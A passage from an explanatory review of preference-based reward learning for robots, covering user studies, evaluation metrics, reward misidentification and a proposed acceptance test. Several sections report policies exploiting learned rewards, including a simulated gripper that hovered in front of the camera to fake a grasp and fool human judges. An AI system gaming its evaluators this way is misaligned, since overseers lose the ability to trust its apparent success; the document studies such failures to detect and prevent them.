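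Ten people taught the robot once with phrases and once with comparisons, giving 20 answers each time. Half used phrases first. After every five answers, they rated the run with the highest learned reward. Ratings over the whole session were significantly higher with phrases (p < 0.05). The table shows how many people found each method satisfactory in three respects.

| Respect | Phrases | Comparisons |
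|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Survey scores were 23.9% higher on average for phrases. Each answer also took 11.3% less time, even though people had to type, because they watched one run instead of two.

This evidence from real people and hardware is encouraging, but the program chose the comparison pairs at random, so the study doesn't show that phrases beat well-chosen comparisons. The participants had also just used phrases to correct the robot in an earlier study, which gave them practice with only one of the two methods. And the robot picked its best run from 32 recorded ones, so the study didn't test whether the learned reward could train a new policy.

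Another study with ten people compared random runs with runs chosen by information gain, using phrases in both conditions. Survey scores were 8.3% higher for the chosen runs, but ratings of what the robot had learned did not differ significantly. With 20 questions and only 32 runs, even random selection covers most of what there is to show.

Each training phrase described one change to one feature. "Slower near the cup" combines a speed with a place, so handling it would probably require new training examples. Hirota and colleagues say the method is also limited to objects in its pretraining data, and that vague requests such as "be careful around that stove" are still a problem. As with the robot dogs' gaits, people still need comparisons for changes they can't name.

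### Learning from what the person does

People working with a robot also reveal preferences through their actions, without stopping to teach it. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, call these actions *implicit feedback* and combine them with button presses. In their task, a robot passes ingredients to a person assembling a pizza. The person may want the ingredients in a certain order, or only a few on the table at once.

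The program assumes that one set of weights, $w$, describes how the person wants both partners to behave. It treats each of the person's actions as a choice among those available at that moment, using the Boltzmann model that DemPref applies to demonstrations. The reward in the model combines progress on the pizza with the preferences in $w$, and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. If cheese and sauce are both within reach and adding cheese first is worth one point more, a person with $\beta = 1$ adds cheese first 73% of the time. A person with no preference adds it first 50% of the time, so one such action is only weak evidence of a preference for cheese first.

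A button press rates the action the robot took. If the robot had five possible actions, "acceptable" is taken to mean that the chosen action was better than the other four, and "unacceptable" that it was worse than the others as a group. The first interpretation is risky because a person who would have been equally happy with cheese or sauce may press "acceptable" for either.

In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the average error in the weights was 0.15 with both signals, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. The simulated person gave button feedback at every step, which few real cooks would do. Errors were higher when the program used the wrong value for $\beta$.

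The researchers then had 21 people each make three pizzas with a physical Franka Panda arm. Each person chose a preference from a list, and the researchers treated that preference as the correct answer. They estimated $\beta$ from a practice pizza and ran the learning on the recorded data afterwards, so the robot did not adapt while people worked with it.

| Feedback used | Error in the weights | Robot actions that conflicted with the preference |
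|---|---|---|
| Actions and buttons | 0.849 | 36.4% |
| Actions alone | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Buttons alone | 1.005 | 46.6% |

Using both actions and buttons gave the lowest error in the weights, but the effect of feedback type on that error was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Actions alone led to slightly fewer conflicts, which matter more to the user. The results suggest that people's actions contain useful information, but they don't establish that adding buttons improves on actions alone.

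The shared weights are a strong assumption. Like the drivers who wanted a more timid car, a person who moves quickly in a kitchen may want the robot beside them to move slowly. The program would then learn the wrong preference from every quick movement. Habits and slips can also mislead it, since the person never meant them as instructions.

### Turning live scores into comparisons

A person watching a robot learn can also score it continuously, for example by moving a slider between −1 and 1. This produces many scores quickly, but people's standards change as the robot improves. They may reward a robot for exploring at first, then give the same behaviour a lower score once they expect the robot to head for the goal. A reward model trained to predict the raw scores then has to fit contradictory numbers.

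*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) converts the scores into comparisons between clips close together in time. The program takes a window of ten consecutive scored clips, covering five seconds, and compares every pair. The clip with the higher score wins, but a difference of less than 5% of the scale counts as a tie. The window then moves forward by one clip. A reward model learns from these comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model.

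Ten minutes of scoring at this rate gives 1,200 scores and about 10,800 different pairs. The extra pairs add no new opinions, but comparing only nearby clips cancels out slow changes in the person's standards. The method assumes those standards hold steady for five seconds and that each score refers to the clip on screen. Someone who reacts half a second late would score the wrong clip.

The scores came from 50 people in an earlier study, who had watched programs learn three visual games: bowling, finding treasure, and hide and seek. Ji and Chen used these scores to continue training after the people had left. They did not use a physical robot. In all three games, comparisons produced better policies than predicting the raw scores when the scores came from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests. With scores from all 50 people, comparisons did slightly worse at finding treasure.

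A second version handles unreliable scorers by voting. Each person's reward model votes on every pair, and the share of votes becomes the label for training a final reward model. This version performed best overall, and it beat rewards written by experts in the treasure and hide-and-seek games. Training a single model on everyone's data worked better for bowling but worse for the other two games.

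Voting works here because everyone wants the program to find the treasure, so most disagreement between the scorers is noise. In the handover example, however, the reward models would split 15 to 15 between fast and slow handovers. The label would be 0.5, and the final reward would again not depend on speed.

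## Checking that the robot learned what people meant

Even when everyone wants the same thing, a robot trained with a reward model that fits their answers can still learn to do something else, and whether anyone notices depends on what they measure.

### What the usual measures can hide

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the work of Bıyık and colleagues, researchers can compare the learned weights $\hat w$ with the true weights $w$. A common score is the cosine similarity:

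$$\cos(w, \hat w) = \frac{w \cdot \hat w}{\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \hat w \rVert}$$

The similarity equals 1 when the ratios between the weights are exactly right. In the earlier example of the arm and the box, the true weights were (1, 1) and the learned weights were (1, 2). Their similarity is 0.95, which is close to 1, but the arm stopped reaching for the goal once the box moved. The score also doesn't account for anything missing from the list of features, and calculating it requires the true weights, which nobody has for a real person.

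*Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* reports a similar measure, the mean squared error between the five numbers describing the robot dog's walk and a target vector written by an expert. This average mixes different units. Choosing the wrong gait adds 0.4 to the error, but tilting the body 0.3 radians (17 degrees) too far adds only 0.018, although anyone watching would notice the tilt. A small error also means little if the expert had a different walk in mind from the user.

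An engineer can test a reward model against real people's answers by keeping some comparisons out of training and counting how often the model gives the higher score to the option the person chose. This agreement rate depends on how hard the pairs are. Robometer, for example, was much more accurate on pairs of videos showing different tasks than on pairs showing better and worse attempts at the same task.

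Task success doesn't measure how the robot completed the task, so slamming a door shut counts as much as closing it gently. It can also make a bad policy look passable. In a simulated feeding task described below, one policy succeeded in 60% of attempts but averaged −27 on the task's true reward, compared with 129 for a good policy.

Distance to the goal describes only the end of a run, and very different results can have the same average. An average of 6 cm could mean that every attempt stopped 6 cm away, or that half reached the goal and half missed by 12 cm. The measurement can also contain the same errors as the robot's own sensing. Hejna and Sadigh's pushing policy located its block from a tag tracked by two cameras. If an engineer also measures the final distance with those cameras, a tracking error affects the policy's input and the score in the same way.

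Likert ratings, such as scores from 1 to 7, at least show whether people think a behaviour is good. But people use the scale differently, and someone who has never seen a robot dog may give a high score to any that walks.

A win rate avoids the differences in scale but depends on which methods are being compared. A method could match language-guided preference learning's average of about 76% by beating two decent methods 65% of the time and a very weak one 98% of the time. The number of comparisons also overstates the evidence when only a few people made them. In the smaller robot-dog study, five people made all 30 comparisons, so each person's taste determined a fifth of the result.

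### Nine correct answers and a slammed drawer

Suppose a person prefers that a robot arm close a drawer at 20 cm per second. Their score falls by one point for every centimetre per second above or below that speed. The reward model has learned only that faster is better.

| Speed (cm per second) | Person's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −15 | 5 |
| 10 | −10 | 10 |
| 15 | −5 | 15 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
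| 24 | −4 | 24 |
| 100 (not in the test set) | −80 | 100 |

The five test runs make ten pairs, and the model orders nine of them correctly. Its only mistake is to score 24 above 20. An engineer who sees 90% agreement might reasonably start training.

Reinforcement learning, however, searches for the highest learned score that the arm can reach, not just the best of the test runs. If the motors allow 100 cm per second, the policy slams the drawer, which the person would like far less than even the slowest test run. A single comparison that included a slam would reveal this problem, which more test pairs from the same range of speeds would miss.

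The predicted reward keeps rising while a policy exploits the reward model, so the training curve looks excellent. An engineer therefore needs to plot something the reward model doesn't compute, such as the peak force the robot puts on a drawer. If that measurement gets worse as the predicted reward improves, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model.

### High agreement, failed policies

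Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced this failure in three simulated tasks. One was Reacher, and in the other two an assistive robot had to feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on their arm.

The researchers started with an expert policy and replaced some of its actions with random ones, more often in some runs than in others. A script then compared the runs using the true reward. They trained the reward network on 52,326 comparisons per task and tested it on 1,770 comparisons of separate runs. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

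| Task | Agreement on test comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The arm in Reacher folded up and spun. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it, and the scratching robot turned the last part of its arm in circles.

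Poor results like these could also occur because reinforcement learning failed to find a good policy. To check, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the failed policy and the one trained on the true reward. The failed policy scored higher in all three tasks, by 45.0 to 3.4 in Reacher. So the training had worked, and the problem was the learned reward. An engineer can do the same check with any run known to be good, such as a successful demonstration.

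The feeding result arose because the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most of the training runs. The reward network learned to give higher scores to lower *signed* differences between spoon and mouth, which become negative once the spoon passes the mouth. In front of the face, this ranks spoon positions in the same order as distance does. But a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth has a difference of −10 cm, so it scores higher than one touching the lips.

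The number of comparisons also makes the data look more varied than it was. There are exactly 52,326 possible pairs of 324 runs, so the network probably learned from only a few hundred different movements.

Comparing the learned reward directly with the true one can be misleading too. Tien and colleagues used EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that depends on which states and actions the engineer chooses for the comparison. Rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect answers when measured on the training data, but farther from it when measured on the states that policies reached during reinforcement learning. Agreement on test comparisons didn't predict how good the resulting policy would be either. Some models with 99.5% agreement led to worse policies than models with 98.5% agreement that had trained on less data.

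One possible remedy is to penalise the policy for straying from the training data. Tien and colleagues tried this with a second network that estimated how far the policy had strayed. Performance got even worse because the policy could exploit that network too. They think other versions of the penalty might still work.

These experiments collected all their answers before training the policy. In Christiano and colleagues' loop, the next round of clips would show the arm spinning, and the person could reject it. The results therefore apply most directly to reward models that an engineer trains once and does not update. Adding new comparisons during training is a sensible defence if people can see the fault.

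### Features that accompany good behaviour

*Causal confusion* occurs when a reward model relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. In the Reacher data, states with high reward tended to have slightly higher joint speeds, so the network gave speed a small positive value. Such a small mistake can have a large effect. If each unit of speed adds 0.1 points, speed contributes at most half a point in training runs that reach 5 units, but 10 points for a policy that spins at 100 units.

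Tien and colleagues found this by measuring how the predicted reward changed with each input, then checking which inputs took extreme values in the new policy's runs. Removing the joint angles and speeds from the reward network's inputs greatly improved the Reacher policy. This approach didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward needs.

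The scratching task needed an extra input instead. The network had all the relevant measurements but couldn't learn to combine them into a scratching motion, even with more data and a larger network. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

The reward network can also lack an input it needs. In one version of the feeding task, it couldn't observe the food. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling its contents and succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the network could observe the food. A policy trained with the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts even though it couldn't observe the food. An engineer may therefore need to give the reward network information that the policy doesn't need.

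Hwang and colleagues attach written reasons to comparisons to prevent causal confusion. In one test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. In the picking task, the reward model's accuracy fell from 98% to 54% when it used numerical readings, and from 83.3% to 16.7% when it used images. The two image figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model judged by colour alone.

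Varying the colours helped somewhat. A single image-based model trained on four tasks, two where the larger cube was red and two where it was blue, reached 53.3% on the picking task after the swap. Adding the reason "the cube is larger" to each comparison raised this to 96%.

Reasons also helped when only some comparisons included them. With numerical readings and two training tasks, the better of Hwang and colleagues' two methods reached 82% after the swap when every comparison came with a reason, and 78% when only a quarter did. Their other method reached only 63% with all the reasons, so the way a program uses them matters.

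A robot's surroundings can cause the same problem. In another test, the preferred clips of a pushing task had a blue background and the rejected ones had a grey one. After the colours were swapped, an ordinary reward model chose correctly only 23% of the time, while the two methods that used reasons reached 71% and 79%. With a physical robot, lighting could have the same effect if an engineer recorded the good attempts in the morning and the bad ones in the evening.

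A script supplied every answer and reason in these experiments. Real people may give vague or mistaken reasons, and Hwang and colleagues name the lack of real-world tests as a limitation. However, an engineer can run the swap test without collecting reasons, using a physical table and a few objects of different colours.

### When the camera hides the fault

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned instead to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. It learned this because the people judging the clips rewarded what looked like success.

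New comparisons during training couldn't correct this mistake because the new clips came from the same camera. The reward model might also predict the judges' answers to held-out comparisons very well. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. On a physical robot, an engineer could add a second camera or check whether the object rises when the gripper does.

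The failures in the gripper task and in the feeding task without visible food need different fixes. The script that judged the feeding runs took spilled food into account, but the reward network had no input for it and needed one. The people who judged the gripper couldn't see the gap, so they needed a better view, since more network inputs wouldn't have helped while their answers were wrong.

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* recommends judging the acrobatic drone from several viewpoints and showing annotators measurements of the controls along with the video. An engineer can check whether the viewpoint matters with the repeat test used for simulated and real clips, replacing the real robot with a second camera angle.

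In the clearest recent case of a physical robot misleading its judge, an automatic judge called RoboReward gave full marks for corn dropped beside the pot. Reports of physical robots misleading human judges in this way are harder to find, but few experiments have been designed to detect this.

### Real answers and real robots

The table shows how ten of the main hardware studies got their answers. The last column gives the number of people who taught the robot in each experiment.

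| Study and robot | Source of prior | Who answered | What they watched | Where the policy trained | What ran on the robot | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh, Franka arm | Comparisons from earlier tasks | A script | Nothing | Simulator | Reaching and pushing policies | 0 |
| Cao and colleagues, Franka arm | Hand-written partial reward | A script | Nothing | Simulator | Reaching, pushing and picking policies | 0 |
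| Liang and colleagues, Franka arm | General reward model and demonstrations | Nobody; the model scored video | Nothing | On the robot | Policies for a bowl and for corn | 0 |
| Merk and colleagues, drone | None | One annotator | Simulator clips | Simulator | Powerloop and figure-eight policies | 1 |
| Clark and colleagues, Pupper robot dog | Walks proposed by GPT-4 | Users | Candidate walks, real or simulated not stated | Simulator | Walking policy | 5 |
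| Palan and colleagues, Fetch arm | One demonstration per person | Participants | Generated arm motions | Simulator | Reaching policies | 15 |
| Tucker and colleagues, Atalante exoskeleton | Stable gaits from an optimiser | Wearers | Nothing; they felt each gait | No policy training | Selected gaits | 6 |
| Hirota and colleagues, WidowX arm | Phrases matched to motions | Participants | Runs from a set of 32 | No new policy | Recorded runs | 10 |
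| Dennler and colleagues, JACO arm and Blossom | None about the user's taste | Participants | Handovers and gestures | No policy training | Handovers and gestures | 14 |
| Mo and colleagues, Franka arm | A few demonstrations | An operator, by taking over | The arm, live | On the robot | Policies for a bell, a ball and a sand bag | 1 at a time |

Few tests of the full method combine human answers with a physical robot. Hejna and Sadigh used both, but in separate experiments, as did Cao and colleagues. In both studies, volunteers taught simulated robots, while a script provided the labels for the physical arms. The drone flew a policy trained on human answers, but the annotator had judged only simulator clips.

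When people did judge a physical machine, the program usually just tuned a few settings or weights, or picked from existing motions. None of these ten studies had people compare runs of the physical robot, trained a neural network to learn a reward from their answers, and then trained a new policy on that reward. The exoskeleton and handover studies are good evidence that comparisons can be used to tune a physical device. They provide little evidence about the failures described above, because a program that selects from prepared gaits has few opportunities to exploit a faulty reward.

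The samples are also small. Apart from the operators who took over the Franka arm, 51 people taught the robots in these ten experiments. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* calls applications to physical systems scarce.

### An acceptance test

The following test starts with cheap, safe checks before moving to the physical robot. The engineer should write down what counts as a pass before starting and keep the test comparisons out of training.

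1. **Try new scenes.** Move the objects, change their colours and the background, and include cases where a suspicious feature points the wrong way, such as a small red box beside a large blue one. Ask for about 50 new comparisons and measure how well the reward model predicts them. If it gets 80% right, its true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between 67% and 89%, so only a large drop from the original test set is informative. Then run the policy in the same scenes.

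2. **Bring in new judges.** Show the policy's runs to people who didn't teach the robot, from at least two camera angles. Tell them what the robot was supposed to do and ask them to point out anything that went wrong. Their job is to spot spills, collisions and faked grasps. They can't decide whether the robot matches someone else's taste, so the original user should judge the style.

3. **Search for bad runs with high rewards.** In simulation, train several policies on the learned reward from different random starts, and let some train for much longer than planned. Add some deliberately bad runs, such as a slammed drawer or a gripper hovering in front of the camera. Score them all alongside a run known to be good, then watch 20 drawn at random from the highest-scoring ones. Even if all 20 look fine, up to about 14% of such runs could still be bad. If a bad run outscores the good one, add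 comparisons that include it, retrain, and return to step 1 with different scenes.

4. **Remove the prior.** Train a second policy with the same number of answers but without the pretrained model, the language model's suggestions or the demonstration. Train a third on the prior alone, with no answers. If the second policy does as well as the full method, the prior wasn't needed. If the third does as well, the robot may have learned nothing from this person.

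5. **Compare again on the physical robot.** Keep the speed and force limits on, and match the starting positions within each pair. Have the user compare the new policy with the best alternative from step 4, or with the robot's existing controller, without knowing which is which. With 20 pairs, someone choosing at random would favour one side 15 times or more in only about 4% of cases. Also ask whether each run was good enough to use, because the better of two policies may still be poor. Record collisions, failed attempts and interventions separately, since a high win rate doesn't make up for an unsafe run.
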